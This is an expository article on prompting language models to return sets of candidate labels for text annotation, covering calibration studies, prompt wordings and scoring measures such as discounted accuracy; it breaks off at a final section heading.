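# Asking language models for a set of possible labels instead of one

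## Labelling with language models and the cost of a forced answer

Text labelling, or annotation, is the sorting of pieces of text into categories from a predefined list. Banks sort customer messages by what the customer wants, and social scientists sort posts and speeches by stance, emotion or political leaning. People once did most of this work by hand, but large language models now do a growing share of it. The model is given the text and the list, and usually must name exactly one label. This is called a single-label answer, or forced choice. The alternative is a set answer, in which the model names every label that might be correct. A set answer misses the correct label less often, but it is less informative, and a person or a program still has to choose among the labels.

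The TREC question dataset is a widely used example. It is named after the Text REtrieval Conference, where systems compete to find short answers to factual questions in a large collection of documents. *Learning Question Classifiers* (Li and Roth, 2002) divides such questions into six types by the kind of answer they call for: abbreviation, description, entity, human, location and number. The type narrows the search, so a system that has labelled "What Canadian city has the largest population?" as a location question can ignore the names of people. Entity is the loosest type and includes animals, foods, diseases, languages, vehicles and much else.

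*Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to sort the questions. The prompt lists the six types and the finer classes within each, then asks the model to identify the question "into one of the six mentioned types". The model replies with a single type. After labelling thousands of questions this way, a researcher can count the labels, use them in a regression, or train a smaller model, called a student model, on them.

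### What a single label leaves out

A one-word reply usually omits the probabilities the model gave to the other labels. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) describes the usual formal setup, in which the model produces a probability for every label on the list. The predicted label is the one with the highest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence.

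Suppose that for the question "What is bipolar disorder?" a model assigns a probability of 45% to entity, because the answer is a disease, and 40% to description, because the question asks for a definition. It splits the remaining 15% among the other four types. For the question about the Canadian city, it assigns 99% to location. Its replies, "entity" and "location", look equally certain.

If there are 500 questions of each kind and the probabilities are accurate, the single labels will be wrong on about 275 of the doubtful questions and 5 of the easy ones. Nearly all the errors are in the doubtful half, but the labels alone don't show which questions belong to it. If the model had named both leading types on the doubtful questions, it would have missed the correct one about 75 times instead of 275.

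Xia and colleagues note that when an unsure model gives a wrong label, the computation is wasted, a student model may learn the mistake, and someone has to find and correct the error. Keeping only one label also discards information that may matter for statistics. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) considers a researcher who uses labels in a regression, and compares keeping the probabilities of all the categories with keeping only the most likely category.

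### Calibration and overconfidence

One remedy is to ask the model how confident it is. This helps only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds its accuracy. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average those differences, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. Zero is a perfect score, and 0.20 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 20 percentage points on average.

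Recent models can still be badly overconfident. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on 9,852 yes/no labelling decisions from six datasets. In each, the model judged whether a text contained a particular kind of error, such as a false fact or a contradiction, and stated a probability for each verdict. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 percentage points. It gave at least 90% confidence on 88% of its decisions, and those decisions contained 69% of its errors. A reviewer who rechecked only the less confident decisions would read about 12% of the items and find about 31% of the mistakes, which is better than checking at random but still misses most of them. The study used one prompt design per task, so a different wording might have produced other numbers.

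Overconfidence varies across models. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) had 19 language models label texts for emotion, politeness, misinformation and the like. They added one line to each prompt asking for a confidence from 0 to 100. The table shows results for five of the models, and each figure is the median over 15 tasks.

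| Model | Calibration error | Share of items with confidence of 90% or more | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

Ibrahim and Zaki ran the OpenAI and Google models at a low reasoning setting, which may account for part of the spread. Some models state too little confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which answered 55% of the questions correctly, was severely overconfident.

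Good calibration is also not enough to identify doubtful questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model has zero calibration error if it gives every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. For example, a TREC labeller that is right on 80% of questions and reports "80%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are the same for doubtful questions as for easy ones.

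Part of the trouble may come from asking a model to judge its own answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions with four options each. They presented each option, right or wrong, either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they measured it, when the option appeared as the model's own reply. GPT-5.2 showed the same tendency, with gaps of 8 to 22 points.

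Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences for a question should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own, and to between 135% and 243% when the options appeared in the user's message. Confidences that a model gives one label at a time therefore cannot be used directly as the probabilities in the 45/40 example.

The experimenters supplied the answers presented as the model's own and deliberately made three in four wrong, so the size of the gap may differ for labels a model has actually chosen. Still, a labelling pipeline that asks for a label and then asks "how sure are you?" uses the same setup that inflated confidence here. Moving the answer into the user's message lowered the average calibration error for stated percentages from 0.61 to 0.43, which is still poor. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues trace most of the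 miscalibration to instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

Researchers who use a model's stated confidence to filter their data can make their results worse if that confidence is misplaced. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, used GPT-5-nano to score about 4,000 sentences from minutes of the US central bank's rate-setting committee, according to whether they leaned towards tighter or looser policy. They then estimated how the committee's stance moved with consumer prices. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's labels. Keeping only the sentences on which the model stated a confidence above 90 cut the slope further, to 0.026, less than a third of the slope with human labels. The size of the effect is uncertain because the minutes came from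 just 37 files.

### What a set answer is

A set answer names one or more labels from the list that the model treats as possibly correct. For "What is bipolar disorder?" it might be "description or entity". The idea is older than language models. Li and Roth let their 2002 classifier return several types for one question because the later steps of a question-answering system could search under all of them.

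In a set answer the labels are alternatives, and the user normally expects one of them to be correct, whereas in a multi-label task several labels are true at once. A news story about a football club's bankruptcy, for example, belongs under both sport and business, and an answer that gives only one of them is incomplete. The two kinds of output are easy to confuse because both are lists of labels. Li and Roth called question sorting a multi-label task in their 2002 article, although their annotators had given each question exactly one label. In a longer version from 2004, they called it multi-class, the usual term for a task with one correct label out of several, and explained the classifier's output as a group of labels that they were 95 percent sure contained the correct one.

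Abstention, where the model gives no answer, signals doubt but loses any partial information about the label. For example, a model may have all but ruled out location, number, human and abbreviation, leaving description and entity, but a refusal doesn't show this. Refusals also complicate scoring. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted each one as a random guess with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would have inflated the scores of models that refused most often on hard questions.

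A single label with a confidence score shows how much doubt there is, but not which other labels are plausible. "Entity, 45%" could mean 40% on description, or 11% on each of the five other types. A person checking the label would have one serious alternative to consider in the first case and no obvious place to start in the second. The full list of probabilities would distinguish the two cases and give more information than a set of labels. But none of the services through which Ibrahim and Zaki reached their 19 language models returned usable probabilities for the words the models produced. Without those probabilities, a user has to ask the model to express its doubt in words, for example by requesting a set of possible labels.

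### Two sources of doubt

Model uncertainty arises when only one label is correct but the model cannot determine which. For example, "Who was Galileo?" asks for a description, so a model might well be uncertain between the labels "description" and "human". The TREC scheme places descriptions of persons under "human", so that is the only correct label. A model that applied the scheme more accurately, or made better use of the prompt, would give only that label.

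An item is ambiguous when careful people could defend more than one label for it. Li and Roth give the example "What is bipolar disorder?", which fits both the definition class (part of description) and the disease class (part of entity). Similarly, the answer to "What is the PH scale?" could be a definition or a number. More knowledge does not remove this kind of doubt. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) treats disagreement among annotators as a property of the task that no correction can remove, not as noise in the labels.

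Ambiguity depends on the list of labels as well as on the text. "What do bats eat?" could go under food, plant or animal in the finer TREC scheme of 50 classes. All three belong to entity in the coarser scheme of six, so the question is not ambiguous there.

The sets "description or human" for Galileo and "description or entity" for bipolar disorder look alike, and a user cannot tell from the answer alone which kind of doubt produced each one. The reference labels do not help much either, because Li and Roth had their annotators choose one label per question "for simplicity". A model that picks the other defensible type for bipolar disorder therefore counts as wrong. Scoring against a single label also affects the calibration figures above. Ibrahim and Zaki measured confidence against one agreed label per item, on subjects where trained annotators disagree, so some of the apparent overconfidence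 may come from defensible choices that were scored as wrong.

### The price of a wider answer

The miss rate is the share of items whose correct label is absent from the answer. Adding a label to an answer can lower the miss rate but never raise it, so a lower miss rate alone does not show that the answers are better. A model that answers every question with all six types has a miss rate of zero, but its answers give the user no information.

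Adding a second label lowers the miss rate even if that label is chosen at random. If single-label answers are right on 70 questions out of 100, adding one of the five remaining types at random to each answer will correct about 6 of the 30 misses. The miss rate falls from 30% to 24%, while the set size, the number of labels per answer, doubles from one to two.

The 2002 classifier did much better than that. Its top label was correct on 91.0% of the 500 test questions, and its sets, which averaged 1.54 labels, contained the correct label on 98.8%. Adding the same number of extra labels at random would have raised the figure to only about 92%. Li and Roth had the classifier add labels, up to a limit of five, until their combined probability reached 95%, so the extra labels went mostly to questions where the top label had a low probability.

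## How the request for a set is worded

A request for a set answer can differ from an ordinary labelling prompt by only a few words, but those words change what the model has to judge. Xia and colleagues wrote three versions of their TREC prompt, which share a task description and list of types and differ only in the closing instruction.

The single-label version closes with "Please identify the question into one of the six mentioned types", and the model returns only its best label.

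### Adding labels when unsure

The add-if-unsure prompt keeps the single-label instruction and adds the sentence "If you are unsure about your answer, please include other potential choices." The model has to pick a preferred label, decide whether it is unsure, and if so choose which alternatives to add. A program that needs exactly one label can keep the first and ignore the rest.

This prompt relies on the model to detect its own uncertainty, but many models are confident when they are wrong. A model that is 95% confident in a wrong label is unlikely to add another. The order of the steps may make this worse. The model writes its preferred label before it considers alternatives, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer as more likely to be correct when it appears as their own. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 added only about seven labels per hundred TREC questions, although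 its single labels were wrong on 29 per hundred.

The prompt also leaves "unsure" undefined. One model might add a label whenever its confidence is below 90%, and another only when it is below 50%, so the same instruction can produce sets of very different sizes. A researcher could state a threshold, for example by asking for any other label with at least a 10% chance of being correct. The result would then depend on how well calibrated the model's probability estimates were.

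### Asking for every possible label

The all-possible prompt replaces the single-label instruction with "Please identify the question with all possible choices of the six mentioned types." Because this wording does not mention doubt, the model can compare each type with the question and list those that fit, without first assessing its own uncertainty. This may help with an overconfident model, which might assign high confidence to entity as the label for "What is bipolar disorder?" and still list description as another type that fits.

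The reply is a plain list and may not show which label the model rates most likely. If a later step requires that label, the researcher has to ask for the labels in order of likelihood.

This prompt can produce lists that are too long, because almost any label is possible in some sense. For example, someone who asks what bipolar disorder is might want its code number in a diagnostic manual, so "number" is a possible type. The prompt doesn't specify how unlikely a label must be for the model to leave it out. Some studies instead ask both human and model raters for all "reasonable" options, which sets a somewhat higher bar.

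The model may also misinterpret "all possible choices," which can mean alternatives of which only one is correct, or labels that are all true at once, as in a multi-label task. Under the multi-label reading, the model might not list both entity and description when only one of them can be correct and it could be either. The researcher can prevent this by stating that exactly one label is correct and asking for every candidate.

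All three versions of Xia and colleagues' prompt tell the model to classify the question as "one of the 6 given coarse classes". The all-possible version then asks for all possible choices, so the model has to reconcile the two instructions, and some models may name fewer labels as a result. Other prompts avoid this problem by telling the model how many labels to pick or by asking about each label separately.

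Xia and colleagues present both set prompts as a way to give language models "ambiguity aversion", which they describe as a human tendency to behave conservatively under uncertainty. Economists use the term more narrowly to mean a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Suppose a person wins a prize for drawing a red ball, and can draw from an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or from an urn with an unknown mix. Many people choose the known mix, even though they have no reason to think the other urn holds fewer red balls. The analogy is loose because these people are choosing between two gambles, whereas a model that names two labels is hedging. The case for these prompts therefore depends on how they perform on labelling tasks.

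### Asking for a fixed number of guesses

A K-guesses prompt asks the model for its K best guesses, usually with a probability for each. The researcher chooses K, so the model doesn't decide how many labels to give. The approach became popular through work on question answering in 2023, when researchers mainly wanted better confidence scores for a single answer rather than the set itself.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that when models available at the time were asked for one answer and a confidence, most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, typically in multiples of five. One of the prompts they tested as a remedy for this high confidence was "Provide your K best guesses and the probability that each is correct". They reasoned that a model that has to name rival answers will spread its confidence more sensibly among them.

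The prompt comes from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), which borrowed the idea from psychology. Experiments by Charles Lord and others in the 1980s suggested that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives before answering. Tian and colleagues asked models for one, two or four guesses with probabilities, kept the guess with the highest probability as the answer, and measured how well calibrated that probability was. The table gives the calibration error (lower is better) for two of the models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

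| Model and question set | One guess | Two guesses | Four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.198 |
| Claude 2, TriviaQA | 0.072 | 0.049 | 0.072 |
| Claude 2, SciQ | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.048 |
| Claude 2, TruthfulQA | 0.345 | 0.359 | 0.274 |

Asking for four guesses helped a great deal on the science questions but made GPT-4 worse on trivia, where it was already well calibrated. This is likely because listing alternatives lowers the model's confidence in its top guess on most questions, whether or not it has reason to doubt that guess. The effect corrects overconfidence but can make a well-calibrated model underconfident.

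Two other results from the same experiments fit this explanation. When Tian and colleagues rescaled the one-guess confidences with a single parameter fitted to the data, GPT-4's error on the science questions fell from 0.201 to 0.084, more than half of the improvement that four guesses brought. They also measured how well the confidences ranked the answers, which would let a user keep the most reliable ones. On the science questions, GPT-4 scored 0.843 with one guess and 0.815 with four, where higher is better. The extra guesses made the confidences more realistic on average but no more useful for identifying mistakes.

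For labelling, the prompt's main drawback is that it fixes the number of guesses. With K set to two, the model has to name a second type for "What Canadian city has the largest population?", although location is the only sensible one. If a question has three plausible types, two guesses are too few. Because every set is the same size, only the probabilities can indicate how uncertain the model is. To get shorter sets for easy questions than for hard ones, a user has to choose a probability cut-off and drop the guesses below it.

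### Asking for a full distribution

The probabilities in a K-guesses reply can add up to more than 100%, as can the separate confidences that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues collected. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) deals with this by asking for a verbalized probability distribution, a list of possible answers whose probabilities must sum to 1. Its prompt for open questions allows fewer than five answers and always includes "None of the above", which covers every answer the model has not listed. In a labelling task, that option is useful only if some items may fit none of the categories.

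Wang and colleagues compared three prompts: one asked for a single answer with a confidence, one for two guesses with probabilities, and one for a full distribution. The table shows GPT-4.1's calibration error on three sets of multiple-choice exam questions. The questions resemble labelling because the model chooses from a given list.

| Question set | Approximate accuracy | One confidence | Two guesses | Full distribution |
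|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical) | 94% | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.073 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 80% | 0.172 | 0.092 | 0.045 |
| MedXpertQA (harder medical) | 40% | 0.564 | 0.402 | 0.290 |

Asking for a distribution worked best on the two harder sets and worst on the easiest. DeepSeek-V3 showed the same pattern. On MedQA, its error was 0.029 with one confidence and 0.096 with a distribution. As with the four guesses on trivia, the prompt probably lowered confidence even where near-certainty was justified. A researcher with an easy labelling task may therefore get worse probabilities by asking for a distribution. GPT-4.1's accuracy hardly changed, averaging between 71% and 72% over the three sets under all three prompts.

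The requirement that the probabilities sum to 1 accounts for much of the improvement. When Wang and colleagues removed it, GPT-4.1's average error on the multiple-choice questions rose from 0.136 to 0.223. When a program then divided each probability by their total, the error fell to 0.109, lower than when the model itself made them sum to 1. However, rescaling by program helped mainly on the hardest questions, and it made the confidences slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The step takes almost no computation, so it is worth testing in a labelling pipeline alongside the instruction.

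Asking for more guesses did not have the same effect. On MMLU-Pro, the small model Qwen3-4B had a calibration error of 0.230 with two guesses and 0.233 with four. When it had to rate every option, and the ratings did not have to add up to a set total, the error was 0.216, but its top-choice accuracy fell from 71.6% to 69.5%.

Listing alternatives can also make a model's answer less accurate. On olympiad mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy was 73% when it gave one answer with a confidence, 68% with two guesses and 67% with a distribution, and its calibration worsened too. Wang and colleagues suggest that a step-by-step calculation leads to a single result with no natural second choice, so the model has to invent one. This is less of a problem when labelling from a fixed list, because the alternatives are already in the prompt. Still, the accuracy of the top choice needs checking whenever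 a prompt asks for more than one label.

### When more than one answer is correct

All these calibration tests count only one answer as correct. For *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) built 12,000 factual questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. A typical question asks for one person who received a certain award within a range of years, and a question with a wider range has more correct answers.

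Llama 3.1 70B answered 48% of questions correctly when there was one possible answer and 62% when there were six. Under a K-guesses prompt, its average confidence fell from 82% to 57%. The model was therefore most confident on the kind of question it most often got wrong, even though it appeared better calibrated with six answers, where the gap between confidence and accuracy was 5 points instead of 34. When Wang and colleagues mixed all the questions together, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one only 48% of the time, slightly below chance, compared with 61% for questions with one correct answer.

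The model's average confidence was less sensitive to the number of answers under the single-confidence prompt, falling only from 95% to 92%. But the model was badly overconfident throughout, and on the mixed questions a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one only 56% of the time.

Some items are ambiguous, such as "What is bipolar disorder?", which could be labelled entity or description. If the probabilities have to sum to 1, a model may give each label about 50% either because it treats both as defensible or because it treats only one as correct but can't tell which. A K-guesses prompt that asks for the probability that each label is correct could in principle separate the two cases, because a model could give both labels 95% if either would be acceptable. For this to work, the researcher must tell the model whether more than one label can be correct, and must not rescale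 the probabilities afterwards.

### Asking for several weighted estimates

Some researchers have recently asked models for several estimates of one number instead of several answers. In a typical prompt, the model gives five probabilities for the same statement and a weight for each, and a program computes the weighted average. They hope this will stop the model from jumping to 0% or 100%.

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) tested this on everyday inferences, such as whether it has rained given that the ground is wet. The model gave a probability before and after learning something that made the inference stronger or weaker. In all 15 model set-ups, asking for five weighted estimates instead of one made the replies look more cautious, with 7 to 39 percentage points fewer answers at the extremes. But in many set-ups, the probabilities also moved less in the right direction when new information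 arrived, with a loss of nearly 14 points in the worst case.

That study's data recorded only the direction in which a probability should move, so they could not show whether the estimates were accurate. A follow-up, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026), used problems with calculable answers to compare asking for several estimates with asking for several estimates and weights. Asking for weights raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points on problems about updating a probability and by 2.05 points on problems about combining the success rates of two groups. The gap between answers to the same problem phrased in terms of success and in terms of failure also widened by 3.88 points.

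Asking for weights changed the estimates themselves. When Jhang compared weighted and plain averages of the same estimates, using replies that already contained weights, the results differed by less than 0.1 points, so the averaging was not the cause.

The effect of asking for several estimates also varied by model. In one test, the model learned that an event had happened and then gave its probability, so the correct answer was 100%. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one increased the error of gpt-oss-120b by about 11 points and reduced that of Claude Sonnet 5.5 by about 4.

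These studies concern numerical judgments, not labels. Five estimates of one probability can be averaged, but two candidate labels remain alternatives, so the size of the error cannot be applied to set answers. The finding is still a reason to test requests for labels with probabilities separately from requests for labels alone, because asking for numbers could change which labels the model names.

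### Making a fair comparison of wordings

Any rewording of a prompt can change the labels a model gives, even when the meaning stays the same, so a difference between a prompt that asks for one label and a prompt that asks for a set may be partly due to the wording. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) gave two small models 500 TREC questions in 20 equivalent wordings, each asking for a single label. Liu kept the formatting fixed and set the temperature to zero, which removes nearly all the randomness from a model's choice of words.

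GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 39% to 76%. GPT-4o mini's best prompt began "Examine the meaning of the question and identify the type of answer", and its worst began "If someone asks the following question, what kind of answer are they expecting". Both prompts then listed the same six types in the same order.

GPT-4o mini's results across the 20 wordings had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. Xia and colleagues' add-if-unsure prompt raised the hit rate on TREC by less than four points over the single-label prompt, and rewording the same request could plausibly produce a difference that large. Their prompts may be more stable than Liu's, since they describe each type in detail and include worked examples, while the wordings that Liu quotes give only the names of the types. Liu also wrote all 20 prompts alone, tested two small models, and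 did not test requests for sets. Even so, results from one wording of each prompt are weak evidence about the effect of the kind of request. A better test would use several wordings of each request and report the spread.

How much the wording matters depends on the task and the scoring. Liu repeated the test on 1,200 political statements, which the models rated on a six-step scale of truthfulness. With partial credit for near misses, GPT-4o mini's average score varied only from 0.755 to 0.770 across wordings. Liu concludes that factual knowledge keeps the answers stable. But many individual labels still changed, and pairs of wordings produced identical labels for just 46% to 71% of the statements.

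Combining answers from several wordings makes the result depend less on any one wording. On TREC, GPT-4o mini gave the same label under two different wordings about 71% of the time. When Liu took the most common label from ten wordings, two such combined answers agreed about 95% of the time. This method takes ten times as many model calls, and it can make a mistake that the wordings share more consistent without correcting it.

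Within each version, a fair comparison keeps everything except the request the same. The main things to hold fixed are:

- **Label descriptions.** If only one prompt explains that "human" covers descriptions of people, it will do better on "Who was Galileo?" for reasons unrelated to sets. Mistakes in the descriptions matter too. Xia and colleagues' prompts list the codes for the types in a different order from their names, so that, read literally, the code for description stands for abbreviation. Later lines give the correct pairs. All three prompts contain the same error, so it does not obviously favour one of them, but it may lower the quality of every answer.
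- **Label order.** A model may favour labels near the start or end of a list. The order should be the same in every prompt, or vary at random in the same way.
- **Temperature and model version.** Xia and colleagues used one version of GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.3 for all three prompts. Some randomness remains at that setting, so repeated runs are useful.
- **Answer parsing.** A program has to turn the reply into labels. If it simply searches for type names, it will read "description, not entity" as a set of two. Single-label replies contain fewer such traps, so a careless parser can make set answers look wider than they are. Asking for a fixed output format reduces the risk, provided that the format allows one label as easily as several.

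Worked examples in the prompt are harder to equalise. For most tasks, Xia and colleagues gave the model ten examples that a language model had written and labelled with one type each. Using the same examples in all three prompts keeps the comparison controlled, but a model that sees ten single labels may imitate them and name fewer labels than it would with the instruction alone.

One study gave the all-possible prompt examples with several labels, then trained a student model on the resulting sets. The student's accuracy rose from 87.8% to 89.6% on TREC but fell from 76.0% to 74.7% on a banking dataset with 77 categories. With no examples, accuracy was 87.0% on TREC and 68.5% on the banking dataset. These results give no general rule about which kind of example to use, so a careful comparison would try both. Student accuracy is also an indirect measure of the sets' quality, because training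 can correct some of their faults.

### One question in each wording

The table shows how each request might look for the questions about bipolar disorder and the Canadian city. Every prompt would also list and describe the six types. The replies are invented for a model that has the same probabilities as in the earlier example and expresses its doubt accurately.

| Request | Reply for bipolar disorder | Reply for the Canadian city |
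|---|---|---|
| **Single label:** "Identify the question as one of these types." | Entity | Location |
| **Add-if-unsure:** "Identify the question as one of these types. If you are unsure, include other potential types." | Entity, or possibly description | Location |
| **All-possible:** "Identify the question with all possible types from this list." | Description, entity | Location |
| **K-guesses, with K = 2:** "Give your two best guesses and the probability that each is correct." | Entity 45%, description 40% | Location 99%, entity 1% |
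| **Full distribution:** "Give a probability for every type. The probabilities must sum to 1." | Entity 0.45, description 0.40, number 0.05, abbreviation 0.04, human 0.03, location 0.03 | Location 0.99, entity 0.01, all others 0 |
| **Weighted estimates:** "Give five estimates of the probability that the type is entity, each with a weight. The weights must sum to 1." | 30% (weight 0.1), 40% (0.2), 45% (0.4), 50% (0.2), 60% (0.1); weighted average 45% | 0% (weight 0.3), 0.5% (0.2), 1% (0.2), 2% (0.2), 3% (0.1); weighted average 1% |

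## How single answers and set answers are compared

Accuracy is enough to compare two labellers that each give one label per item. When one of them can give several, the comparison also has to account for how many labels it gives. Researchers can report the hit rate and the set size separately or combine them into one score. A single score makes prompts easy to rank, but researchers have to decide how much to penalize a correct answer for containing an extra label, and that decision can reverse the ranking.

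### Hit rate, set size and narrowing

Suppose there are n items and a list of C possible labels. For each item, s is the set of labels in the answer and |s| is its size.

- **Hit rate (H)** = number of items whose correct label is in s, divided by n
- **Average set size** = sum of |s| over all items, divided by n
- **Narrowing score** of one answer = (C − |s|) / (C − 1); N is the average over all items

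The narrowing score is the number of labels an answer rules out, divided by the total number of labels minus one. It is 1 for a single label and 0 for the full list. With the six TREC types, a pair rules out four labels and scores 4/5, or 0.8. The score does not depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong single label also scores 1.

Xia and colleagues combine the two averages in an F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

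F1 = 2HN / (H + N)

For single-label answers N is always 1, so a labeller that is right on 70% of items has an F1 of 1.4/1.7, or 0.824.

Xia and colleagues call the hit rate "1−α-error", where α is the miss rate, and the narrowing score "β-coverage". These names are easy to misread because "coverage" usually means the hit rate elsewhere in research on set answers. The measures come from *Candidate Label Set Pruning* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which starts with a list of candidate labels for each training item and removes those that are probably false. There, "coverage" describes how much of the list the pruning removes.

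### Why the F1 score can mislead

How much a second label lowers this F1 depends on the number of possible labels. A pair gets a narrowing score of 75/76 (0.987) in the banking dataset, which has 77 labels, but only 2/3 (0.667) in a news dataset with four topics. Yet a person choosing between two labels has a similar job in both.

Suppose again that single labels are right on 70% of items, which gives an F1 of 0.824, and that another prompt produces a pair of labels for every item. To match that F1, the pairs need a hit rate of 70.7% when there are 77 possible labels and 84.8% when there are six. With four labels they cannot match it, because even a hit rate of 100% gives an F1 of 0.8. In the 77-label task, adding a random second label to every single-label answer would double the number of labels to check but lower F1 only to 0.822.

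In the 77-label task, a single label and a pair both get nearly all the credit for ruling out labels, so the score barely separates the two kinds of answer. Giving more credit for ruling out 75 labels than for ruling out two is reasonable, but it means that F1 values from tasks with different numbers of labels are not comparable.

Another weakness is that F1 combines two averages instead of scoring each answer. A labeller that lists all six TREC types for half the questions and one wrong type for each of the others gives no useful answers, but its H and N are both 0.5, so its F1 is also 0.5.

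### Discounted accuracy

Discounted accuracy avoids both problems. An answer with |s| labels scores 1/|s| if it contains the correct label and 0 if it does not. A correct single label scores 1, a pair containing the correct label 1/2, and a set of three containing it 1/3, regardless of how many labels there are to choose from. When every answer is a single label, the average score is ordinary accuracy.

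*Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives the formula from a betting game. The house pays 1 for a correct bet and accepts bets on single labels only, so a labeller with a set of k labels has to bet on one of them. If the set contains the correct label, picking at random with equal chances wins with probability 1/k, whichever label is correct. No other way of picking guarantees as high a probability. A correct set of k labels is therefore worth 1/k.

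With this score, a pair never has a higher expected score than the best single label. Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the probabilities that each label is correct, from highest to lowest. The best single label has an expected score of p₁. The best pair scores 1/2 with probability p₁ + p₂, so its expected score is (p₁ + p₂)/2, which cannot exceed p₁ because p₂ is no larger than p₁. For the bipolar disorder question, where the top two probabilities are 45% and 40%, the pair has an expected score of 0.425 and "entity" alone has 0.45. The same is true of larger sets, since the average of several probabilities cannot exceed the largest.

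Discounted accuracy puts set prompts at a severe disadvantage. If the single label is always one of the labels in the set, set answers can score higher only when the single label is right less often than a random pick from the set.

### Adding risk aversion

Zaffalon and colleagues use two physicians to illustrate what discounted accuracy misses. One always names every possible disease, and the other always names one disease but is no more accurate than guessing. If there are two diseases, both physicians have an expected discounted accuracy of 1/2. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) argues that a risk-averse hospital manager should prefer the physician who names both, because that physician scores exactly 1/2 for every patient, while the guesser scores 1 for some and 0 for others. Xia and colleagues' F1 would rank the guesser higher, at 0.667 compared with 0 for the physician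 who names both diseases.

A risk-averse user prefers a certain score to a gamble with the same average. Zaffalon and colleagues represent this preference with a utility function, which converts each discounted accuracy into its value to the user. A wrong answer is worth 0 and a correct single label 1, but the function is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening, so a correct pair is worth more than 1/2. They suggest a value between 0.6 and 0.8, and use 0.65 in their experiments. A longer journal article, *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2012), describes the resulting measure as an objective component plus one that reflects the decision-maker's aversion to risk. Researchers now commonly use 0.65 and 0.80 for a correct pair, with 0.80 representing stronger aversion.

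Risk aversion matters less when someone pools many decisions. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with an online trader, who cares about the total from a day's trades. They show that, for two common utility functions, the advantage of naming every label over guessing one eventually shrinks towards zero as the number of decisions grows. A researcher who counts thousands of labels is more like the trader.

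A correct pair can also be worth more than 1/2 for a practical reason: a reviewer or a program may be able to pick the correct label from it more often than a coin toss would. If a reviewer succeeds 80% of the time and the review takes no time or money, a correct pair is worth 0.80 even to someone who is not averse to risk.

### When a second label is worth adding

Let u be the value of a correct pair. The best pair has an expected utility of u(p₁ + p₂), and the best single label has p₁. The pair is better when

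u(p₁ + p₂) > p₁

Subtracting u·p₁ from both sides gives u·p₂ > (1 − u)p₁, and therefore

p₂ / p₁ > (1 − u) / u

The second label has to be more than about 0.54 times as likely as the first when u = 0.65, and more than 0.25 times as likely when u = 0.80. When u = 0.50, which is discounted accuracy, it would have to be more likely than the first, which is impossible because the labels are ranked by likelihood.

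For bipolar disorder, the ratio is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89, so the pair is better whether u is 0.80 or 0.65. For the question about the Canadian city, the ratio is about 0.01, so "location" alone is better. For an item with probabilities of 60% and 20%, the ratio is 0.33, and the better answer depends on u. The single label has an expected utility of 0.60, while the pair has 0.64 if u is 0.80 and 0.52 if u is 0.65.

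Whether to add a second label depends on how close its probability is to the first label's, so low confidence in the first is not enough. If a model gives entity 45%, the same as for bipolar disorder, but gives each of the other five types 11%, the ratio of second to first is only 0.24, and the single label is better at both values. An add-if-unsure prompt, which ties extra labels to doubt about the first answer, may therefore add labels when a single label would be better.

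### The best set of any size

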